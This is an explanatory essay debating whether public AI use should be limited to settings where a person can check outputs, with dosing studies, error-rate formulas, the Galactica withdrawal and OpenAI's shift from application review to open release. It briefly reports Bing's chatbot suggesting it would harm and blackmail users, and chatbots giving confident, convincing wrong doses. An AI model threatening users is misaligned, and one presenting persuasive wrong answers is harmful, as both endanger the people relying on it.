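# Should public use of AI be limited to settings where a person can judge the output?

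## What the question asks, and who does the judging

More than a billion people now ask general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini medical, legal, financial and personal questions. Some of the answers are wrong. Usually nobody checks an answer before it reaches the person who asked, so that person alone decides whether to believe it. The debate over public use of AI is about whether this is acceptable and, if not, whether to restrict who may use the systems or add people to check the answers.

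In an invented but realistic case, an older woman with weak kidneys takes a tablet that leaves the body through the kidneys. Someone asks a chatbot how much she may take, and it answers with the usual adult dose, which is too high for her. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) gave four chatbots the medication lists of 100 geriatric patients and scored 1,600 answers. For three of the four, possible harm rose as kidney function fell, though the average harm was mild. The answers date from October 2024, so they come from old models.

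Suppose a pharmacologist exploring an idea about dosing gets the wrong answer. She looks the drug up in a reference work, sees the mistake and loses a few minutes.

Suppose the patient reads it at home. She would need to know that the dose is too high for her, but many people do not know the dose limits even for drugs they buy without a prescription. In *Assessment of Self-Medication Behaviour in Response to Dental Pain in Two Populations*, a French study, 43.2% of one group of dental patients and 36.4% of the other knew the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol).

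Alternatively, her doctor reads the answer first, and she is safe if the doctor notices the error, which takes attention as well as training. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses in severe kidney injury. One answer, from Claude, gave sound equations but then a dose of 320–400 mg a day for a 10 kg toddler, when the literature supports 800–1,200 mg. The researchers warned that equations can look "quite convincing" to someone reading quickly.

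### What the terms mean

Four terms recur in the argument:

- Public-facing deployment means offering an AI system so that members of the public receive its outputs directly, with no professional in between.
- Exploratory research is work in which an output serves as a lead or a hypothesis, and somebody tests it before anyone acts on it.
- Informed personal use is use by an informed user, someone who knows the system can be wrong and has the knowledge, time and means to check the answer at hand.
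- High-stakes use is use in which relying on a wrong output can seriously harm health, liberty, money or legal rights.

Whether a user is informed depends on the answer at hand. The pharmacologist is an informed user when she asks about a dose, but probably not when she asks about a dispute with her landlord. She may also lack the time or the reference work to check an answer. Hambrick and colleagues observed that chatbots may appeal most where specialists are scarce, and that people there may be the least able to spot a subtle mistake. They found the same chatbots valuable for generating hypotheses and finding literature, but advised against relying on them alone to dose critically ill patients.

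The stakes also depend on how a product is used, rather than on the product itself. In *Certainly, Here is a Blog Post* (2024), Irina Raicu discussed a Google director's explanation that the company's chatbot did not check its answers before showing them because checking is often unnecessary, for instance when someone has asked for a poem. Raicu replied that checking remains critically important for other questions people ask the same chatbot.

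AI companies have had to draw this line in their own rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists "high-risk" recommendations, including starting, stopping or adjusting a medication, "including dose". It excludes general information, such as how a treatment works, unless it is applied to an individual's circumstances. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, gives this distinction some support. It concludes that using a chatbot's output to decide on treatment may be riskier than using it only for diagnostic information.

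A general question can still lead to a high-stakes use, however. The woman with weak kidneys could ask for the usual adult dose, receive a correct general answer and apply it to herself. That is a high-stakes use under the definition used here, because she would be relying on an output that is wrong for her.

### Three places for human judgement

The user can judge the output. Nobody else has to be available, and the user often has information about the case that the system lacks. But the protection depends on how much that user knows at the time.

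Professional review means that a qualified person judges an output, and can change or stop it, before anyone relies on it. Anthropic requires something close to this for high-risk recommendations. A person with the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law demands one, must review it before it goes as advice to someone who might rely on it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, forbid building or offering tools that give others tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, housing and credit without human review.

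A clinic that builds an advice service on one of these models therefore has to involve a professional. When a patient uses ChatGPT at home, the patient does the judging, both legally and practically. After an earlier revision of OpenAI's rules in 2025, the law firm Baker Donelson noted in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that users could still ask the chatbot for medical, legal and financial advice. The company warned them in its terms that the output might be wrong and was no substitute for a professional. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as a way for AI makers to shift liability to users.

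In after-the-fact review, monitors examine all or a sample of a system's outputs after release, and correct or suspend the system if they find errors. This is too late for a patient who has already taken a tablet on the system's advice, but finding one error can protect people who ask later. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes chatbots for rheumatology patients that drew their answers from uploaded treatment guidelines. Some answers were wrong because the guidelines did not yet include recent drug approvals. Someone who notices this can replace the outdated guidelines, which corrects later answers that depend on them.

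Monitors make mistakes as well. In the rheumatology study, a language model rated 6,291 answers and classified 6.0% as incorrect with potential for harm, but its ratings agreed only weakly with physicians' ratings.

Official and trade sources classify human oversight a little differently. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also counts human involvement before deployment. Testing at that stage can reduce wrong outputs, but nobody is yet judging the answer a particular patient will receive. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect.

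The trade publication Clinical Leader (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who accepts, changes or rejects each output, from a human "on the loop", who watches a system run and can intervene. It adds that many systems sold as "in the loop" are really "on the loop". So a patient who is promised "human oversight" can't tell from that phrase whether anyone read the AI's answer before she did.

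### Misjudgement and misuse

The question concerns people who rely on an output in good faith and misjudge it. Governments and companies also restrict AI to prevent deliberate harm. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would first give the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The company explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that this limit was meant to protect against misuse.

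Restrictions meant to protect users from bad output and restrictions meant to prevent misuse treat expertise in opposite ways. Someone who can tell a sound dose from a dangerous one is safer with a chatbot's medical answers, so her knowledge is a reason to give her access. But the ability to tell working attack code from broken code makes an attacker more dangerous. A pharmacist's licence is good evidence that she can check a dose, but it isn't evidence of her intentions, so a gatekeeper worried about misuse has to ask who the applicant is and what the work is for.

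In one document, Anthropic lets people doing certain security or life-science work apply for adjusted safeguards and requires people giving high-risk advice to have a qualified reviewer. The question of whether to limit public AI to settings where a person can judge the output concerns the second kind of rule, so arguments based on cyberattacks or weapons do not answer it.

### Counting the errors that remain

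Three quantities determine how much protection a human judge gives. The error rate, e, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that the judge recognises as wrong. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the judge wrongly changes or discards.

Of all outputs, a share e is wrong, and a fraction 1 − c of those slips past the judge. A share 1 − e is right, and the judge spoils a fraction f of those. Adding the two gives

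final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The formula assumes that a judge who recognises an error prevents it from doing damage, and it counts every false rejection as an error.

Suppose, using invented numbers and f = 0, that one system is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 80% of the errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and 20 of those get through, or 2% of all answers. Another system is wrong 1% of the time, and its users catch only 10% of the errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 are wrong and 9 get through, or 0.9%. Poor judges with a very accurate system can therefore end up with fewer errors than good judges with a mediocre one. Evidence that the public misses most mistakes is not enough to prove public use unsafe, because the number of errors that get through also depends on how often the system is wrong.

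As a system improves and e falls, c may fall too, because people who seldom see an error may stop looking for one. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs.

False rejections can undo the benefit of judging altogether. A judge lowers the final error rate only if

ec > (1 − e)f

In the second system above, users save one answer in every 1,000. If they also spoiled two of the 990 correct ones, they would do better to accept every answer. Some research on human review sets this problem aside. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes reviewers are always right, which amounts to c = 1 and f = 0. This simplification is deliberate, since the paper is about how to spend a limited review budget. Applied to public AI, it would assume that users can judge the output correctly, which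 is the point in dispute.

Errors also differ in severity, so expected harm is the number of errors multiplied by their average severity. If each of the 9 errors left by the more accurate system did three times as much damage as each of the 20 left by the other, the more accurate system would do more harm overall, 27 units against 20. Missed errors and false rejections may also need separate weights. A patient who distrusts a correct answer and phones a pharmacist loses very little, but one who believes a wrong answer and stops a medicine she needs may lose a great deal.

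Severity also helps to decide when review is worth its cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) contains a rule for fields in financial documents that carries over easily. Let L be the loss from an error, k the cost of a review and r the error rate that remains after review. Accepting an output at once has an expected loss of eL. Reviewing it has an expected loss of k + rL. Review is the better choice when

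(e − r)L > k

For a poem, L is close to zero, so review is a waste of time. For a dose, L may be very large, so even a reviewer who removes few errors can be worthwhile. But if the reviewer removes none on balance, so that r is no lower than e, review isn't worthwhile however large L is. According to the paper, a working version may also have to allow for delay, differences in skill between reviewers, and errors that reviewers introduce.

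### Where the positions part

Some people would limit AI outputs to exploratory research and informed users, arguing that other people cannot reliably tell a wrong answer from a right one. Supporters of wide access argue that public use does more good than harm, even counting the errors. A third group would allow public use with human review that increases with the stakes.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Restriction is justified only if ordinary users catch few of the AI's errors and those errors are frequent or severe enough to matter. Graduated review is justified only if professionals catch substantially more errors than users do, without spoiling many correct answers, and someone will pay for it. If professionals catch hardly more errors than users do, review adds delay and a false sense of safety.

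Supporters of wide access can accept that users judge AI output badly and still be right, if what people would otherwise rely on is worse. Testing this requires error rates for the alternatives as well as for the chatbot. *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children*, a study at a Saudi emergency department, found that only 24.5% of caregivers had given an accurate dose. Experts can also make more errors than chatbots. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared answers to questions about weight-loss surgery and found that 17.34% of the experts' responses were incorrect, against 5.36% of the chatbots'. Both studies are narrow. The Saudi one did not test whether a chatbot would have improved the doses, and half of the chatbots' incorrect answers about surgery were potentially harmful or misleading.

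## The case for limiting use to research and informed users

The case for restriction begins with how companies build chatbots. A large language model (LLM) learns from a huge body of text to predict which words come next, and its developers then adjust it towards answers that people rate as helpful. Neither step guarantees that an answer is true. Several authors have drawn conclusions from this, and their claims can be put together as one argument:

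1. A fluent answer carries no reliable sign of being wrong. As the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* (2022), "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer".
2. Harm comes from relying on an answer, not from generating it. "The way in which LLMs are used determines the resulting harms," according to Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*.
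3. Only someone able to check an answer can stop a wrong one from doing harm. Mittelstadt and his co-authors think the models can be helpful "in expert hands", but call them "dangerous but convincing tools" when nobody examines the output critically.
4. Public release removes the assurance that such a person is there. Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, recalled that the designers of early databases could rely on trained professionals to use them, whereas search engines serve "everyone with internet access".
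5. Release should therefore wait, or stay confined to people who can check. Marcus and Rempel Garner, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* (2023), suggested "controlled AI research with a pause on large-scale AI deployment".

Of these writers, only Marcus and Rempel Garner propose holding back public release. Shah and Bender ask for transparency about a system's limits, its sources and the commercial interests behind it. The Oxford Internet Institute announced in a press release, *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers* (2023), that the models "should be restricted to protect scientific truth", but Mittelstadt and colleagues, in their paper, mainly ask people to use them differently. A reader can accept everything these scholars say about fluent text and still oppose limits on access.

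### Galactica

On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, and withdrew the public demonstration two days later. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) had trained it on a curated collection that included 48 million scientific papers, and they hoped the model would be "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

Meta AI reported that the largest version of its language model Galactica chose the right answer 26% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects. Two other open models scored 21% and 19%. The Galactica team wrote that language models needed a way of verifying their outputs before anyone built production applications on them. In the model's documentation, *Galactica 120B* (2022), Meta AI named researchers as the primary intended users. But the company had encouraged everyone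 to try the demo, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022).

Scientists soon found Galactica summaries that credited real authors with nonexistent papers, as Vice reported in *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*. The Signpost (2022), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, described a text on the health benefits of eating crushed glass and an article about Soviet bears in space, with fake citations. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*.

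Almost anyone can see that eating glass is a bad idea, but Black needed his own knowledge to recognise the errors in his examples, so they support the case for restriction better. Mittelstadt and colleagues later drew the same distinction, judging subtle inaccuracies in a confident tone more dangerous than obvious hallucinations (content that a model has made up).

On 17 November the developers paused the Galactica demo and offered the models to interested researchers, in a statement printed in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". A year later Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, defended the project in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023). She said Galactica was a research project and never a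 product, and that it hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. She said Meta had taken the demo down so that people "were not misled into using it".

LeCun had a point, since the people who posted the strange outputs were testing the system, not relying on it. The open demo also let specialists from many fields try Galactica, and they exposed its faults within days. But Pineau conceded much of the case for restriction in her explanation, because a tool that suits researchers who know its limits can mislead people who expect a finished product.

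OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Meta closed the demo. ChatGPT had the same weakness, which OpenAI acknowledged at launch. Within a year it had 100 million weekly users, according to VentureBeat.

Galactica, now outdated, answered from its training alone, took in about 1,500 words at a time and could not read images. Current chatbots can search the web, run code and read long documents. They still make errors, which can be much harder to notice than Galactica's claims about bears in space. Claude, for example, gave sound equations but then got a toddler's antibiotic dose wrong.

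### What a reader can tell from the text

Competent writing used to be some evidence of competent work, because it took effort and knowledge to produce. Language models have weakened that connection. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that after ChatGPT came out, users posted thousands of incorrect answers generated with it on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The answers were in the right style, so experts had to vet them before the site could remove them. Within a week, Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT.

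A chatbot can also leave out clues that other sources show alongside an answer. Shah and Bender imagined someone in the United States who wants to phone a 24-hour advice nurse and does not know that the right number depends on her hospital or insurer. A list of search results shows which organisation runs each service, so she at least has a chance of noticing. A chatbot may give her one number with no sign that it belongs to a different hospital or insurer, and she might not find the mistake even if she read the answer carefully.

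Part of the problem is the single-answer format, which predates chatbots. In 2021, Google's search engine answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which around 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender argued that a single direct answer sounds final and implies that the question's assumptions are true.

A wrong answer could still come with a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an experiment in which a language model assessed the accuracy of its own answers far better than chance. Developers could show such assessments to users, and Mittelstadt and colleagues want chatbots to give sources and indications of confidence by default. Many chatbots now link to the web pages they draw on. These links restore some of what Shah and Bender feared people would lose, but only for readers who open them and understand the pages.

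In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), the two still worried that their field was "rushing ahead with a technology without sufficient study" of how people would use it. Bender repeated the criticism in *Information Access as a Public Good* (2024), after Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, made some silly mistakes. People still mistake generative AI for a system that retrieves information, according to *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026).

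### Who relies on the answer

Shah and Bender cite other researchers' example of someone taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, who asks a chatbot how many drinks he can have that evening. A wrong answer endangers him once he acts on it, perhaps within hours. The same answer would be harmless in a collection of chatbot mistakes. This supports the claim that harm comes from reliance, although some outputs, such as abuse or racist text, can hurt people who don't believe them.

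However, the person who relies on an output may not be the person who asked for it. On Stack Overflow, one person generated the answer and others might have used it. Wachter similarly worried that researchers could generate scientific articles that other people read and trust. Limiting access to informed users would not protect the public if those users passed on unchecked answers, so the limit also needs a rule about what users may publish or share.

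### Checking without being an expert

How easily someone can check an AI's answer depends on the task as well as on the person. If only someone able to check can prevent harm, limits on use could therefore take the task into account, rather than simply admitting experts and excluding everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a test based on tasks. In 2022 they thought language models were already useful for three kinds: tasks where the output is easy to check, such as finding a bug in a program; tasks where truth doesn't matter, such as writing fiction; and tasks for which the training data contains a source of truth, such as translation, since the web has many pages in more than one language.

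Narayanan and Kapoor's test fits the quantities introduced earlier. A programmer who runs the corrected program soon sees whether it works, so the catch rate is high. An error in a short story does no harm, so the loss is close to zero. Someone who asks for a translation from Vietnamese usually can't check it, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept this use because the error rate is low.

Translation is a serious exception to the argument for restriction, because accuracy alone can justify some uses by people who can't check the output. The dispute is then about how accurate a system must be for each use. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that "even a 10% failure rate is too high" for many applications, and they advised against using ChatGPT for health questions. They were judging a chatbot released in 2022, and their conclusion might not hold for better models.

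Some tasks look easier to check than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study in which Copilot, a programming assistant, produced insecure code 40% of the time. A beginner can run such code, see it do what he wanted and never notice the security hole.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "zero-shot translation", in which the user supplies reliable material and asks the model only to convert it into another form, so that the answer is easier to check. "Zero-shot" means that the developers did not train the model for that particular conversion. Examples include turning bullet points into prose, data into code for a graph, or a technical text into plain language. Mittelstadt and colleagues expect this to save a good deal of work in laboratories, where staff spend time moving data between machines with incompatible formats.

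They illustrated the method with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a summary of the law in October 2023, the response wrongly listed explicit consent as a requirement for processing personal data. When they instead asked it to summarize a list of facts based on guidance from the UK regulator, the response correctly listed consent as one of several legal bases. The example used only one pair of prompts and an old model, so it doesn't measure how well the method works. The researchers also warn that the output can still contain false information.

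The method does not require the user to be an expert. The woman with weak kidneys could paste in the leaflet from her medicine, ask for the section on kidney disease in simple words and compare the result with the original. She would still have to know how weak her kidneys are, and many people ask a chatbot because they have no reliable document to paste in.

A developer can supply the document instead, as the makers of the rheumatology chatbots did with treatment guidelines. Some of those chatbots' answers were still wrong, so reliable source material does not remove every error.

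### Waiting and confining

Once a company releases a chatbot like ChatGPT to the public, informed users such as pharmacologists can still use it, but the company no longer knows who is reading the answers. Shah and Bender ask designers to think of young children, people with limited literacy who use voice interfaces, and highly educated people searching outside their own field. Many people belong to that last group whenever they ask a chatbot about something new to them.

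Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, made their proposal in February 2023, shortly after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot had made headlines by suggesting it would harm and blackmail users. Marcus and Rempel Garner presented it as a middle course between doing little and banning the new systems outright. Research would continue under controls, but companies would stop releasing open-ended chatbots to hundreds of millions of people until there was an effective safety framework. They compared this with new medicines, which go through small trials before larger ones.

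Others made similar proposals that spring. Sutcliffe (2023), in *Large language models don't need a pause on research*, called for "an immediate product recall". Marcus also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he stressed that the proposed pause would leave the vast majority of AI research alone. He objected that companies were deploying unreliable systems very widely and quickly.

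The comparison with medicines is a better argument for delaying the public release of chatbots until they pass trials than for limiting them to informed users. A drug trial tests whether a drug does more good than harm in the people who take it, not whether they can judge the pharmacology, which most can't. Once regulators approve a drug, uninformed people may use it, often with a doctor's prescription. By this precedent, a chatbot that passed its trials could go to the general public. Someone who wants to limit chatbots to informed users has to explain why passing a trial would not be enough.

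Companies have already released AI to the public, so a restriction now would take some access away from more than a billion people. It would also be hard to enforce for models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are already public. After the trouble with Galactica, Meta asked researchers to fill out a form to get its next model, Llama. About a week after the release in February 2023, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, according to VentureBeat. Nobody can recall every copy of a downloaded model, though a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can still close accounts.

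### Does better accuracy settle the matter?

Mistakes may become harder to spot as chatbots improve, which would weaken the objection that the argument describes the chatbots of 2022 and that current ones are wrong much less often. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this objection. They wrote that models were learning to sound convincing as quickly as they were improving, "so we suspect it's getting harder for even experts to spot mistakes". This was a conjecture, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. Automation bias may grow as errors become rarer, and the errors that remain after training may be the ones that human raters failed to notice.

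A more accurate system can leave its users worse off if they become less careful. In the earlier example, the system was wrong 10% of the time and users caught 80% of the errors, so they missed errors in 2% of all answers. Suppose a new version is wrong only 5% of the time, but users have relaxed and catch only half of the errors. They now miss errors in 2.5% of all answers.

If the new version were wrong in 1% of its answers, however, no more than 1% could get through, even if users caught nothing. Let e₁ and c₁ be the old error rate and catch rate, and e₂ the new error rate. Leaving false rejections aside, the improvement lowers the number of errors that get through, however careless users become, whenever

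e₂ < e₁(1 − c₁)

When a system is wrong 10% of the time, users who catch 80% of its errors are left with errors in 2% of its outputs. Because they might stop checking a more accurate system, they are sure to benefit from one only if its error rate is below 2%. Users who catch just 10% of the errors are sure to benefit once the rate falls below 9%, since they lose little if they stop checking.

Supporters of restriction say that the public catches few errors, which complicates their case. If they are right, the public gets nearly the full benefit of any gain in accuracy, because people who catch few errors have little checking to lose. The concern that users will overlook errors once they become rarer applies mainly to informed users, who would keep access under a restriction.

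Supporters of restriction have a better answer when they point to the severity of errors, because the average error rate can drop while the remaining errors affect the people with the most to lose. The kidney study described earlier points to this risk. A patient with failing kidneys therefore needs to know how accurate a chatbot is for people like her, which she can't learn from a score averaged over all patients.

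### Experts make mistakes too

Mittelstadt and colleagues admit that subtle inaccuracies "can convince experts and non-experts alike". Lawyers, for example, have filed court documents containing citations invented by chatbots. One objection is that if experts also miss errors, there is little reason to restrict chatbots to them.

Researchers who use the models raise a related objection. In a debate published by Binz, West and colleagues (2025), one group of scientists argued that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with human collaborators. Colleagues also make confident mistakes, and science copes without forbidding collaboration. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar comparison when they call the models research assistants whose work needs fact-checking. Both comparisons depend on checking being routine. A researcher who gets a promising hypothesis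 from a chatbot still has to run the experiment, which can expose an error she missed. A patient at home usually has no such test before she takes the tablet.

The case for restriction depends on informed users catching many more errors than other people do, even if they miss some, without rejecting too many correct answers. The habit of checking may contribute more to this than expertise does. The pharmacologist in the earlier example noticed that the dose was wrong because she opened a reference work. An expert who trusted her memory and skimmed the answer might have missed it.

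### Telling informed users apart

Even if informed users catch most errors, a restriction works only if someone can identify those users. A professional licence is the easiest thing to verify, but requiring one would admit a pharmacist who asks about employment law and exclude a patient who has read about her own rare disease for 20 years. Asking people whether they are informed would not work well either, since people unaware of the gaps in their knowledge may sincerely say yes.

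A company could limit which questions a model answers instead of who can use it. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers consider accepting only prompts in areas where a model has reliable training data or can pass an agreed confidence threshold. The company would then not have to judge the user, but the woman with weak kidneys could still ask for the usual adult dose and take it.

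## The case for wide public access

The woman with weak kidneys would hardly need a chatbot if she could call a pharmacist, but many people have no pharmacist, lawyer or financial adviser to call. Some supporters of wide access base their case on this lack of alternatives. Others cite adults' free-speech right to inform themselves, what companies learn by releasing a product, or the power of courts to make companies pay for harm afterwards. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and the free-speech argument partly undermines the one about courts.

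### Access

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observes in a post against banning chatbots that therapists work limited hours and charge more than some people can pay. The same is true of most professionals. The people best able to check an AI's answer are mostly professionals or people who know one, so limiting AI to them would give its benefits to those who already have good help.

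In *GPT-3 Leukemia Information Assistant*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor described having nobody to ask about a brother's leukaemia. The brother died at 13, when the contributor was seven. Their father was a bricklayer and their mother had dropped out of high school. The parents could not research the disease themselves, and "the doctors were too busy to explain". The contributor, who now runs a company that makes AI tools, wanted software that explains a diagnosis to families.

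Some people cannot check an answer, however well informed they are. Huddleston mentions people with visual impairments, who can have ChatGPT describe their surroundings. A blind man who asks what is in front of him cannot look for himself, so a strict rule that users must be able to check answers would exclude the people who gain most from the description.

In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI, accused some critics of "contempt for ordinary users". He did not see how they could call GPT a defective product that experts know not to trust and also demand its removal to protect everyone else. He feared that the public would come to see "AI safety" as a code word for elitists who want to keep the technology for themselves.

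The criticisms that AI is unimpressive and that it is dangerous are compatible, since a defective smoke alarm is both. The case for restriction also doesn't require contempt for anyone, because even a computer scientist is outside his field when he asks about his kidneys.

The stronger objection to wide access is that an AI's answer helps only if it is good enough, and people with no professional to ask may be the least able to tell whether it is. Whether access helps them depends on what they would do without it.

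Suppose, with invented numbers, that people end up with a wrong answer 25% of the time when they guess, 10% of the time when they use a chatbot and 3% of the time when they ask a professional. For every 1,000 questions, the chatbot prevents 150 errors among people who would have guessed. It adds 70 among people who would have asked a professional and now don't bother. If s is the share of users who would otherwise have asked a professional, open access reduces the total number of errors when

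150(1 − s) > 70s

This holds if s is below about 68%. But if the chatbot left people with a wrong answer 30% of the time, it would make both groups worse off, and the lack of a professional would be no reason to offer it. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires figures on unmet need and trials of real chatbots, including therapy chatbots.

### Autonomy

Even if a chatbot left some people worse off, a liberal could say that people are entitled to take that risk. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, makes the free-speech version of this argument in *The case for treating adults as adults*, a response to lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had caused adult users psychological harm.

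FIRE sees a chatbot as a tool of expression, like the printing press. A person decides what to ask it, which responses to keep and what to do with them. American courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effects of their speech, even when the harm seemed foreseeable, and FIRE wants the same protection for adults' conversations with AI. Otherwise, it argues, the state would decide which messages are too dangerous to hear. FIRE would answer misleading or false ideas with more speech, and it considers "the freedom to err" part of adulthood.

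Huddleston, writing after a bill in Congress and proposals in several states, also argues that a law allowing only "beneficial" chatbots would be hard to apply because officials would have to decide which ones qualify. An exception for education might cover a tutoring program from Khan Academy, an online school, but not a student who uses a general-purpose chatbot for the same purpose. Huddleston thinks a ban would probably raise constitutional problems for both designers and users, since governments have less restrictive options. For example, they could require disclosure that a user is talking to a chatbot, although she has doubts about broad disclosure rules too.

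The constitutional part of this argument applies only to limits imposed by the American government. The First Amendment does not stop a company from limiting its own product, and other countries have different laws. The precedents FIRE relies on concern the emotional effects of speech, so courts might treat a wrong dose or filing deadline differently.

The moral part applies more widely, but it assumes that users can tell what they are getting. Someone who buys a political pamphlet knows that it contains opinions, whereas the woman with weak kidneys thinks she has found out how much she can safely take. If she knew that the dose was risky and took it anyway, respect for her autonomy would be a reason to leave her alone. But she wants a safe dose and believes she has one, so the error prevents her from getting what she chose.

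More speech is a weak remedy when a chatbot gives a patient a false answer. Some readers of a false newspaper article will write in to correct it, but only the patient sees the chatbot's answer. She could ask a second source, but she would need some reason to doubt the chatbot.

If people can't judge an AI's answer, that is a stronger reason to tell them how reliable the answer is than to keep it from them. An adult who knows how often a chatbot is wrong for patients like her can decide for herself whether to trust it.

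The argument from autonomy is weaker when a person's capacity for judgement is in question. FIRE defends the freedom of adults and objects to extending child-safety rules to them, so its case leaves room for protecting minors. That case is harder to apply to people in crisis, because illness may have impaired the judgement it relies on. FIRE mentions a man who reportedly became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and later took his own life.

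FIRE argues that a standard built around the most vulnerable users would treat every adult as if they were on suicide watch. This is a good objection to a uniform restriction, but a weaker one to a safeguard that starts only when a conversation shows signs of a crisis.

### Learning by release

OpenAI argues that a company cannot find all of a model's faults in the laboratory and should release models gradually, watch how people use them and adjust, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's history is a useful test of this argument because its early rules were close to those that supporters of restriction want.

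In June 2020 OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 through an API, which let developers build the model into their own products. OpenAI admitted that it could not anticipate all the consequences, so it started with a private beta for selected customers. Applications had to pass a "production review" before going live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky an application was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. OpenAI thought that features such as a human in the loop and limits on who could use an application could make it safer.

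The developers of the leukaemia assistant learned on the forum that OpenAI's guidelines ruled out applications that gave medical advice, so they described their work as a proof of concept. Developers could not build open-ended chatbots either. According to another forum entry, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, people might become attached to such a chatbot, misuse it or turn to it for medical or legal advice.

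OpenAI enforced its rules against the game designer Jason Rohrer, who had built a service on GPT-3 that let people create their own chatbots. One man made one that imitated his dead fiancée. NDTV reported that OpenAI told Rohrer to water down the project or close it, and asked him to add automated monitoring. He refused the monitoring and lost access to the model. Another language model developer had a comparable rule. AI21 Studio's *Usage Guidelines* prohibited automatically posting its models' text to public sites where more than 100 people might see it, unless a human intervened.

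OpenAI's reviewers examined applications but did not, and could not, read each answer before it reached a user. By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Reading all that output would have taken 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

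In November 2021, OpenAI abolished the waiting list, citing progress with its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (Axios, 2021) noted that developers could now experiment immediately but still needed approval for large-scale applications. In October 2022, OpenAI let developers launch without waiting for approval, provided they followed its policies. On 9 November, it stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. In a statement quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company said it expected this change to prevent misuse more effectively and with less friction.

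Three weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of the kind it had told developers not to build. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* described the launch as a test phase to help the company improve its systems through user feedback. In little more than two years, OpenAI had gone from vetting each application to letting anyone with an account ask anything.

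Some of the old caution remains in OpenAI's rules for developers. Its October 2025 policy prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. The wording for November 2026 makes it clearer that the rule applies to people who supply advice, not to a patient who asks for it.

### What OpenAI learned

The best evidence that developers learn about misuse by releasing a model is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), published when reviewers still had to approve applications. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation and malware. It caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways that it had not expected or that were more common than it had expected, such as spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies.

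As a precaution, OpenAI limited the length of the texts that GPT-3 could generate, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to think that short texts might be the greater danger.

Use of the model also exposed weaknesses in academic tests. Many relied on multiple-choice questions or on prompts unlike those people write, and OpenAI found that they often missed the risks it saw in practice. The company built its own measures of toxic text and programs to detect prohibited content, then used both to improve the training data for later models.

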